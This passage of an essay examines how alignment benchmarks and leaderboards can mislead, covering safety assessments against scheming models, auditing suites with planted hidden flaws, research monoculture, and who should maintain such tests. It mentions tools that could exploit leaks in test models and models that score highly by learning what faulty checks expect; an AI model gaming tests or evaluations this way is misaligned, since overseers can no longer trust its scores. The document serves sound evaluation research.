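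Using the same model for every method doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a method can include a trick that would improve almost any result. One of the leading methods in Anthropic's April study averaged the predictions of 16 training runs, which often improves accuracy whatever the quality of the labels. In the earlier example, the weak teacher scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, giving a PGR of 0.75. If averaging raises the student to 77%, the PGR rises to 0.85. But if averaging also raises the model trained on correct labels from 80% to 82%, a fair comparison gives 17/22, or 0.77. An organiser can detect this by applying the same trick to the model trained on correct labels. The failed attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that a method may also depend on a particular model's abilities, which is one reason to repeat the final ranking on other models.

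### Counting the same evidence twice

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a suite even when it is realistic and ranks methods correctly. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the step where a developer combines many results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if every AI agent doing the research is trying to help.

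Part of the danger is that alignment research relies on proxies, and people may misjudge how much they can learn about the model awaiting release from success on planted flaws. Training research agents to satisfy human reviewers could make this worse, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

A further mistake can arise even when every individual result is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming, which all rely on the same theory of how a model's character works. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds and each paper doubles the odds against scheming. Ten independent papers would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1%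 + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, some fifty times higher. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

A common suite could make this worse, although Bowkis and colleagues don't apply their argument to one. If twenty groups choose auditing tools by testing them on models that leak their training documents, all twenty tools may fail together on a model that doesn't leak. Their agreement would be very weak evidence, even though it would look strong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure invented by an AI agent would spread to all the later research that optimises for it. A flaw in a popular leaderboard would spread the same way. Groups with separate tests are more likely to make different mistakes, and a disagreement between them might alert somebody to a problem.

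A shared suite makes one source of correlation between results easy to see. An assessor who knows that twenty results come from the same test models can give them less weight than twenty independent results. If the tests were private, they might all depend on the same recipe for making test models without anyone realising it.

Most of the research that Bowkis and colleagues propose needs known-answer tests. They suggest tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't, and finished research problems whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. Researchers could use either to study how people and AI agents make difficult judgements, which a test with planted flaws doesn't measure.

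### What a poor score can rule out

Most of these faults also occur outside shared suites. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier projects that built test models. All 11 measured the planted behaviour, but four tested general conversation only in part, and the other seven did not test it at all. A laboratory that keeps its test models private can leave out the same tests, and outsiders will have no way to find out.

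A shared suite can also include more kinds of models than most groups could produce alone. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made with many recipes, matching the models on how strongly they show their flaws, and including distilled models as difficult cases that are inexpensive to make. The organiser can then publish a ranking for each recipe, so that readers can see whether the top tool leads on every kind of model or only one.

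In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) applied a more formal check from the social sciences to benchmarks that rank models by safety. They combined the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scoring procedures of all five, and ranked 13 models under the different combinations. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one finance model's rank varied by nine places. If the benchmarks measure separate harms, two benchmarks' rankings for privacy should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for privacy and fraud. Only four of the ten kinds of harm passed this test.

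An organiser could do the same with auditing tools. The tools' rankings on flattering models made with two different recipes should agree more closely than their rankings on flattering and self-promoting models made with the same recipe. If they don't, the scores mostly reflect the recipe. AuditBench could support this analysis because it plants every behaviour in four ways. But passing this test would show only that a suite's ranking holds across artificial flaws.

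A poor score can be more informative than a good one. Zhong and colleagues point out that a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule under favourable conditions is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. Recovering the simple rule doesn't mean the tool is likely to succeed at a real audit. Easy tests can therefore eliminate weak methods, even if they can't identify the best of those that remain.

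This reasoning holds only if the test is easier than the real problem for that particular tool and the tool is used well. The logit lens may have done badly on the original Pando models partly because training had damaged the models. Sparse autoencoders did much better on AxBench after researchers changed how they chose the features. Before eliminating a method, an organiser should confirm that the test model still works normally and that at least one other tool can find the flaw.

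When a test is harder than reality, passing it is more informative than failing it. Arcadia Alignment suggests using severe flaws to test methods for removing them, because a method that works near the worst case should also work on milder problems. A method that fails might still be good enough for ordinary flaws. A suite could include both easy and severe tests, but the organiser should report them separately, because a combined average could give the same score to a method that passed every easy test and failed every severe one as to a method that did the opposite.

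## Would leaderboards narrow what alignment researchers work on?

A leaderboard for auditing tools makes work on them easier to publish, fund and point to as progress, but even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether researchers should be building them. If enough researchers are drawn to that work, fewer will work on problems that produce no score, and some of those problems may matter more. Something similar has already happened in AI research as a whole.

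### How one approach took over AI research

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarks helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" dominated by one very productive approach, deep learning, which trains ever-larger neural networks on ever more data. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced formal evaluation to the field. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences for keywords from five approaches to AI, and estimated how the rate of new papers on each changed between 1993 and 2018. They conclude that deep learning grew at the expense of the other approaches.

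Koch and Peterson explain this by how scientists judge one another's work. In most sciences, peer review and citation sort good ideas from bad ones over years, and reviewers weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost and how much an idea explains. A benchmark measures only accuracy and gives a result immediately. Deep learning suited this system because researchers could reliably raise its accuracy by making the models bigger. Once good publications depended on record scores, they write in a passage reproduced in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Several rival methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined quickly after about 2014.

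*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Large networks are hard to understand, so reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything but their scores.

The dates complicate this account. Benchmarking began in the late 1980s, but deep learning took over only after 2012. Koch and Peterson themselves say that benchmarks brought in a wave of new statistical methods in between. Competing approaches therefore coexisted under the same scoring system for about 25 years, until deep learning could raise almost any score with more data and computing power. The counts of published papers also start too late to compare the field before and after benchmarks arrived, and they can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of faster chips and heavy investment by technology companies.

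Given this history, it seems worth checking whether any single approach could raise most of the scores in an alignment suite. Ren and colleagues found that greater general ability already raises scores on some safety benchmarks. A suite made up mostly of such benchmarks could push alignment researchers towards scaling too.

The monoculture also produced most of the progress. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that AI's most dramatic advances came largely because researchers gave up control of their own agenda. The more varied field of the 1960s and 1970s had rival schools that could not agree on what intelligence was or what would count as evidence. DARPA gave the schools' leaders large grants with few conditions. A history that DARPA later commissioned describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

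In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma deep learning once carried, and thinks it might have taken many more years to win acceptance without striking results on ImageNet. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the case against benchmarks, including that they favour large companies, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable. A leaderboard can help outsiders win over a sceptical field if their idea already does well on the test.

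### Ideas that score badly at first

Some good ideas do badly for years, and this is the main concern of *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference. The paper borrows the biological term exaptation, which means a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. An idea can also find a new use, but only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime.

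Around 2000, neural networks looked weaker than support vector machines on benchmarks, and most researchers moved away from them. The LSTM, a neural network design published in 1997, was rarely cited for about a decade before it powered voice assistants. Defenders of benchmarks cite the success of deep learning, but Lotfi and colleagues reply that neural networks could later do well on benchmarks only because a few stubborn researchers had kept working on them.

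This argument is hard to test because nobody can count the ideas that were abandoned. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite work by Klinger and others, who found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. They acknowledge that computing costs and the influence of industry probably contributed.

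One of Lotfi and colleagues' examples suggests that shared scoring doesn't always narrow research. Attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, came from research on machine translation, and they credit a community that kept its own standards of evaluation. But DARPA had been running common tasks in translation since the late 1980s, so shared scoring evidently didn't prevent the invention. The example supports having many communities with different tests more than it supports having fewer tests.

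Lotfi and colleagues think alignment is especially vulnerable to this narrowing. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking, but whether a system is aligned or safe depends on standards that people must work out together and still dispute. An early benchmark could therefore speed up progress towards whichever definition happened to catch on first.

This is too strong as a claim about every alignment test, because whether an organiser trained a model to flatter its users is a plain fact. It applies much better to the choice of flaws. If most toolmakers practise on AuditBench's 14 behaviours, they may come to think of a hidden flaw as something like those 14. A few test-makers can have that much influence. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who tracked datasets from about 400 institutions reported that roughly 12 of them created the datasets that account for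 at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. Researchers used many of those datasets for tasks other than the ones they were made for.

Alignment contests on small models could also repeat the mistake with neural networks. In their April study, Wen and colleagues found that two kinds of idea mostly failed: reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and in-context learning, where it learns from examples in its prompt. A leaderboard would have ranked both near the bottom, but the researchers suspect the models were too weak for these ideas, which might work on more capable ones.

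An organiser could guard against this by keeping the code of low-scoring entries and rerunning it when better models appear. Automated researchers make that easier because they record their failed attempts, which people rarely publish. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences judge papers under several scoring systems at once, such as one for benchmark results and another for novelty, and accept the best from each. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) goes further, arguing that reviewers should value an idea and the experiments designed to test it above small leaderboard gains.

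### Do automated researchers crowd together?

Both Anthropic studies measured how varied their agents' ideas were. The researchers had a Claude model sort every idea into a family of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of ideas in the first family, and so on. H is 0 bits if every idea belongs to one family and 3 bits if the ideas are spread evenly over eight families.

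In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, grouping the agents' methods into 11 families. One team's agents had no assigned directions and soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The other team's agents started with different directions, stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in scores may be luck.

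The score didn't cause all of the crowding. In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and that pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas even without a leaderboard. Lotfi and colleagues cite a related finding from an analysis of 41 million papers, that AI tools increased individual scientists' output but narrowed the range of topics scientists studied as a group.

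The August agents' methods were even more alike. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the methods for power seeking used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. They attribute this to the published research, because the agents had all read the same survey and mostly followed its dominant method.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether assigning directions would help, with more repetition than in April. They ran 21 teams of five agents on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea to share, and seven received a different idea for each agent.

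The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about the value you would get if 10 of the last 11 methods came from one family. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

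The August result is better evidence because each condition had seven runs, but it doesn't contradict the April one. The April agents received only vague directions and had to invent their own methods, while the August agents received a complete human proposal and instructions to implement it faithfully before changing it. Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas worked much worse than vague directions. The studies also used different tasks and versions of Claude.

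Agents may crowd into a family of methods because it works, so crowding isn't necessarily a mistake. When Chen and colleagues restricted one sycophancy team to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, its best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Another team could also use self-distillation (training a model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself), and its best method closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, the figure was 26.4%. Agents also switched methods when another did better, moving from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty.

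Across the ten failures, variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, but scores tend to rise with more attempts anyway, so we can't tell from this whether a more varied team would have done better.

In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues required the agents to be original when working on sycophancy and power seeking. The agents could train a model only after another Claude model, which could search the web, judged their proposed method sufficiently surprising. On a 100-point novelty scale scored by Claude models, the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas had scored 36 and 41, so by this measure they were no more original than the unrestricted agents' ideas.

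The novelty rule raised the benchmark score for sycophancy and left it about the same for power seeking. In the Petri audits, which played no part in the contest, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one. The novel method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no training. A leaderboard would have ranked the novel sycophancy method first and shown no benefit from the novel power-seeking method.

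The evidence on agents so far is about how much their solutions vary when someone else has chosen the problem. An organiser can increase that variety by assigning directions or requiring novelty, although this won't always help. Such rules can't make a contest produce work on a different problem.

### Work that produces no score

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds, according to how people can check it:

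- In "number go up" work, a clear measurement shows whether a change helped. Reducing the rate at which a model cheats is an example.
- In normal science, researchers must also judge whether an experiment was informative and what its result means. They may disagree, but further experiments or mathematics can usually settle the matter.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor mathematics help much, so people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include working out how future systems might become dangerous and planning an overall strategy.

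Carlsmith expects building safe superintelligence to require more conceptual research, although people have a poor record of judging it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can first build an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without needing major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Such a system could then run experiments on ways to check conceptual arguments, such as having AI systems debate them.

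If he is right, leaderboards could do a lot of good early on, even if they cover only part of the field. Research can also move from one kind to another. Debate, for example, began as a theoretical proposal for supervising AI, and researchers can now test it on real models.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. In his example from neuroscience, he wanted to know how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found estimates of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers, and a strict empiricist might decide that the answer depends on the method.

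According to Wentworth, one of the experiments wasn't measuring reabsorption. The experimenters assumed that cells had reabsorbed the chemical once it had left the gap between them, but it can leave the gap before the cells reabsorb it. Someone has to question what the experiment measures to notice this, and more data from the same experiment won't prompt them to.

Carlsmith replies that his categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Once someone has suggested that the two experiments measure different things, a further experiment can probably test that suggestion. Wentworth answers that this works only for ideas somebody has already had. A person can usually check a missing concept that an AI system points out, but has no easy way to verify a report that nothing is missing.

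Both are right about different stages of research, and a leaderboard helps with only one. It can test a suggestion after someone has made it, but it doesn't reward noticing that the test measures the wrong thing. For example, finding the leaks in AuditBench's smaller models helped everyone who used the suite, but it would have earned Arcadia Alignment's researchers no points in a contest. A tool that exploited such leaks could have come first.

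The same applies to failures that nobody has thought to test for, because agents have no score to improve. Someone first has to notice the odd behaviour, decide that it matters and describe it precisely enough to measure.

### Scoring research judgement

A contest could include such work by scoring judgement itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

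1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

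The final test has 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the correct answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, narrowly better than chance, and the rest were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Some errors had simple causes. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals swapped places, and they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question.

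The researchers' disagreements with one another may matter more for a leaderboard. Before the discussions, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after discussion, but only when Baig and colleagues limited the count to judgements made with strong confidence. A single expert's first opinion would therefore be a very poor way to judge proposals.

TASTE also measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, which could make narrowing worse. Lotfi and colleagues argue that strong disagreement among reviewers often marks an idea that challenges the usual framing of a problem. Baig and colleagues had to remove most of the contested pairs to get reliable answers. A model trained to do well on such a test would learn what experienced researchers already like, and an organiser who used it to select projects might reject the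 unfashionable ideas that most need protection.

A test based on outcomes, such as the finished research problems that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, would avoid some of this. An organiser could ask which of several projects turned out to be useful. But judging usefulness may take years, and nobody knows how the rejected projects would have gone.

### Could delegation free people for other work?

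Wen and colleagues predict the opposite, that people could work on a wider range of problems if AI agents took over the ones that produce a score. They argue that alignment has more promising directions than researchers, so working on well-specified problems takes time away from vaguer, riskier projects that need human judgement.

The agents' low cost makes this plausible. Wen and colleagues also report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than devising the methods would have. In Koch and Peterson's account, researchers followed the benchmarks largely for their careers. Agents don't need publications or jobs, so the historical argument is weaker if agents do most of the competing.

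But people still decide where the money and computing power go. If a few days of agent time can reliably produce a better score, funders and young researchers may prefer that to years of uncertain conceptual work. Wen and colleagues also expect designing tests to become the main bottleneck, so researchers may spend much of the time that agents save them on building more tests. Some of that is conceptual work, since someone must decide what to measure, but it is still aimed at producing a score.

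The newsletter Import AI (2026) said the only meaningful human role in the April study was choosing research directions. By August, agents did just as well without starting from a human idea, but people still chose which failures to study and which tests to use. A popular leaderboard would let a few organisers make those choices for much of the field, no matter who ran the experiments.

Publication records could show which prediction is right. Researchers could sort alignment papers by topic and by whether the main claim has a score, then compare topics that gained a public testbed with similar topics that didn't, over several years before and after the testbed appeared. If leaderboards narrow the field, unscored topics should attract fewer papers and new authors after a related topic gains a testbed. If delegation frees people, unscored topics should attract more of both, and some of the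 new authors should have come from scored problems. The comparison would have to allow for organisers' tendency to build testbeds for topics that are already growing.

The number of conceptual papers matters as well as their share. If conceptual papers rose from 40 to 60 a year while all alignment papers rose from 100 to 300, the conceptual share would halve, from 40% to 20%, even though people were doing more conceptual work. Funding records would help explain a real decline, especially if they included rejected applications. If researchers kept proposing conceptual projects and funders rejected more of them, the change would have started with the funders. If researchers stopped proposing such projects, they would have changed direction before funders pushed them to.

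## Who should build, hold and pay for the suites?

The organisers of a popular suite would have a lot of influence over alignment research, because they would choose which failures count and what a method must do to win. They would also have to keep the suite working for years after its launch.

### What a maintainer has to do

A maintainer needs a supply of new test instances, because competitors gradually learn the old ones. It also has to keep the answers secret, run other people's code safely, correct errors, and withdraw a test once its scores no longer separate good methods from bad ones.

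Running leaderboard entries requires steady funding. Scoring one tool on AuditBench takes about 22 million tokens for the investigator agent alone. The maintainer must also run the target models and employ people who can tell a bad method from a program that crashed.

Errors can survive expert review. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them secret, from the non-profit research group Epoch AI. After experts re-checked a random sample early on, Epoch AI reported that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The later review may have counted some milder faults, but the early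 reviewers probably missed many errors. The corrections came 19 months after the benchmark was announced, and few outsiders could have found the errors sooner because they couldn't see the problems.

A maintainer with no models in the ranking is in a better position to retire a test than a competitor is, preferably under a rule published beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If such checks reject every correct solution to 10% of the problems, a model that submits only correct solutions can't score above 90%. One that scores 95% has probably learned what the faulty checks expect, and ranks higher for the wrong reason. OpenAI may well have been right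 about the test, but its own models were among those ranked.

A test can also lose its usefulness suddenly. Epoch AI runs models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving them one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which solved many of these problems, and Epoch AI notes that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. An auditing suite could lose instances the same way if a competitor published the flaws it found.

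### When a competitor pays for the test

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. The exception was a 50-problem set, unfinished at the time of the statement, for which OpenAI would not receive solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

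Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper had not mentioned OpenAI, and that many of the people working on the problems had not known about its involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu as saying the group "should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership from the start.

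None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But even without training on them, a developer can use a large set of worked examples to learn which branches of mathematics to practise and what form the answers take, and OpenAI's rivals had no such examples.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a rough check for an unfair advantage. Suppose a model truly solves a quarter of the problems, and the withheld set is as hard as the other 250. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 13 percentage points between the two sets, so a smaller advantage would be very hard to detect.

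The same arrangement would be riskier in an auditing contest. A company that had seen the planted flaws could train its investigating agent to look for similar flaws, or could do so by accident if descriptions of them got into its training data. Other entrants that used the company's models as investigators would share the advantage, and the ranking would be a poor measure of their tools.

Epoch AI has since tried different terms for a collection of open problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page, it offers access to the programs that check solutions in return for a fee that helps pay for new problems, and it promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. These terms remove the advantage a single sponsor would have, but a fee large enough to support a suite could exclude small groups, and most of the income would still come from competitors.

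### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Equal access can be hard to maintain even on a public leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with a formula that predicts how often model A will beat model B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer A about 64% of the time. A lead of 11 points means about 51.6%.

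*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that providers could choose which results to publish. According to the abstract of the conference version, the one model that came out of this testing entered the public ranking in second place.

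Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had received 29.7%. The operators had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although their official list of retired models had only 47 names.

Arena data could be valuable. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

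Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators, LMArena, disputed much of the analysis. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. They also said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. They objected that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 items, so a gain there may not carry over to human votes.

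The two sides disagreed most about how much a provider gains by picking its best result. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it falls to zero as new votes arrive. It promised that for providers that had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label a score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

LMArena is right that fresh votes will correct the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a company submits 27 identical models and chance typically moves each rating by five points, the top-rated one will look about ten points better than it is. But fresh votes won't correct the rating of a version that suits the people who vote on Chatbot Arena and is no better for anyone else. Singh and colleagues also worried about that kind of overfitting.

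Most alignment suites would lack even the first correction, because they get no new votes. A lucky entry would keep its place until the maintainer made new instances or retrained the method. The remedies Singh and colleagues recommend would therefore matter more for alignment than for chatbots. They want operators to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit each provider to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

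Chatbot Arena has since become a large business under the name Arena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, describes in *$100M in eight months* how it grew from a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, to annualised revenue of $100 million. The Next Web (2026) reports that the money comes from selling performance analyses to AI laboratories and other businesses. Customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*), whose models the leaderboard ranks. This isn't evidence that Arena favours them, but Arena would lose much more revenue by quarrelling with a large customer than with a small entrant. An alignment suite that sold its services to AI companies would be under the same pressure.

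### A blind test with instances from nature

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) avoids several of these problems. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have held a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure by experiment tell the organisers, who publish the molecule's chemical sequence. Competitors submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result.

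Nobody has to invent CASP's test problems or plant their answers, and during the contest there is often no finished answer to leak. For the 2026 round, modelling ended on 31 August, and laboratories had until 1 September to deliver their data. CASP required the laboratories not to publish anything about the structures until modelling ended, and in return invited them to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

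*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 110 research groups from 22 countries made over 128,000 submissions to the contest's 2024 round, and that 56 experimental groups provided the 101 targets.

CASP's organisers separate people who know the answers from those competing. *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they assess, and tells participants not to contact those assessors directly. Competitors can still advise the organisers. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system transformed the contest in 2020, sits on the scientific advisory board. Advising on the direction of a test gives a competitor much less of an advantage than seeing the answers.

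CASP also retires tests. According to Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, AlphaFold's predictions regularly scored in the 90s out of 100 in 2020, while earlier entries had mostly scored between the 30s and 50s. The organisers have since moved towards harder problems, such as how antibodies bind to their targets. In 2026, they dropped single proteins from the contest where groups judge the accuracy of other groups' predictions, after earlier rounds had shown that groups could consistently and reliably estimate the accuracy of their own.

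CASP's call for targets includes a rule of thumb that a structure AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably too easy. The rule leaves competitors room to improve, but it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. To limit this problem, the assessors also apply the previous round's scoring criteria where possible. Choosing tests mainly because the current leader does badly on them can also distort progress.

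In alignment, the nearest equivalent to a laboratory's unpublished structure would be a flaw that arose by accident and that an AI company discovered before release. The company could give a referee the model and a sealed description of the flaw, let competitors' tools search for it, and publish the answer afterwards. Such cases would help with the greatest weakness of planted flaws, which is that nobody knows how closely they resemble natural ones.

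However, the supply of flawed models would be much less reliable than the supply of new structures in biology, because a laboratory gains prestige from a new structure, while a company that donates a flawed model makes its own mistake public. The answer key would also be incomplete, since the model could have other flaws that nobody had found. A referee would need experts to judge whether an unexpected report was a false alarm or a real flaw.

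An auditing contest could also release some targets twice, as CASP does. In 2026, CASP's organisers first published complexes without saying how many copies of each component they contained, then published them again with that information. An auditing referee could first withhold whether a model has a planted flaw, which would measure false alarms. If the model has one, the referee could then say so and let the search continue.

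CASP's weak point is its funding. Its Prediction Center, at the University of California, Davis, credits the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor. That institute is part of the National Institutes of Health, and Chen's article describes legal upheaval at large funders of this kind, which has led scientists to look for money elsewhere. CASP is held every two years and needs to keep its staff and software between rounds, so even a short interruption in one agency's grants could end it.

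The 2026 round nevertheless went ahead, and CASP presented the results in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin won several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best results. A public blind test can evidently still attract strong entries from outside the leading AI companies, although this team had one of China's fastest supercomputers.

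### Four kinds of maintainer

Government laboratories have the best record as referees. NIST ran evaluations for speech recognition and later for TrojAI, so it has decades of experience with secret tests and with running code that entrants submit. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could draw on that experience, and Britain's AISI has already organised auditing games. Neither body sells AI models, but both depend on political support and need companies' cooperation to test the newest systems. Government priorities such as national security could also influence which failures a suite includes.

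Non-profits can move faster and recruit specialists more easily, but they have to raise money, and their main sponsor can end up being a company that competes on the benchmark, as happened with FrontierMath. METR, which measures what advanced AI systems can do, has experience designing hard tasks for agents, and the Center for AI Safety has run a prize competition for benchmarks. A consortium such as MLCommons, whose members include large technology companies, spreads the cost and lets rivals watch one another. But its members share some interests, and they might all prefer a suite of failures they already know how to fix.

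AI companies have the models, computing power and people to build the suites. Anthropic staff and research fellows built AuditBench with colleagues from the University of Freiburg and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacks the usual refusals, to write conversations that demonstrate the planted flaws. Outsiders can download the finished conversations but would have trouble making new ones with the same tool.

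A company's involvement doesn't always bias the result. Kai Fronsdal, one of AuditBench's makers, was also the lead author of Petri, yet the benchmark ranked agents with Petri's reports below agents that could only chat. The risk is greater when a company enters its own tools or automated researchers in a contest it also runs. It would know the answers, decide when to change the rules, and have a commercial reason to advertise a win. Companies are therefore suited to supplying public practice material, such as AuditBench and the weak-to-strong sandbox from Wen and colleagues, but not to holding a final test.

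Universities have the least commercial interest in the outcome and can train the people who will enter the contest. Maintenance is harder for them, because students graduate and funders reward new results more than corrections to an old dataset. Chatbot Arena left Berkeley and became a company. CASP, whose committee is largely academic, has lasted more than 30 years, but it has a dedicated centre and outside laboratories that supply its targets. A university could hold an alignment suite if it had similar support.

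### Dividing the work

No single kind of maintainer is good at every duty, so it makes sense to divide the duties among several kinds. Existing tests already do this to different degrees.

| Test | Who makes the instances | Who holds the answers | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASP | Experimental laboratories | The laboratories, then the organisers | A US research agency |
| TrojAI | NIST | NIST | A US intelligence research agency |
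| FrontierMath | Mathematicians working for Epoch AI | Epoch AI and, for most of the original problems, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Chatbot Arena | The public, through requests and votes | There are no fixed answers | Investors and customers, including AI companies |

Different people wrote, held and paid for FrontierMath's problems, but the contract gave the payer the answers, so separating the roles on paper isn't enough. CASP's division of roles works better because its sponsor doesn't compete and its assessors can't compete in what they judge.

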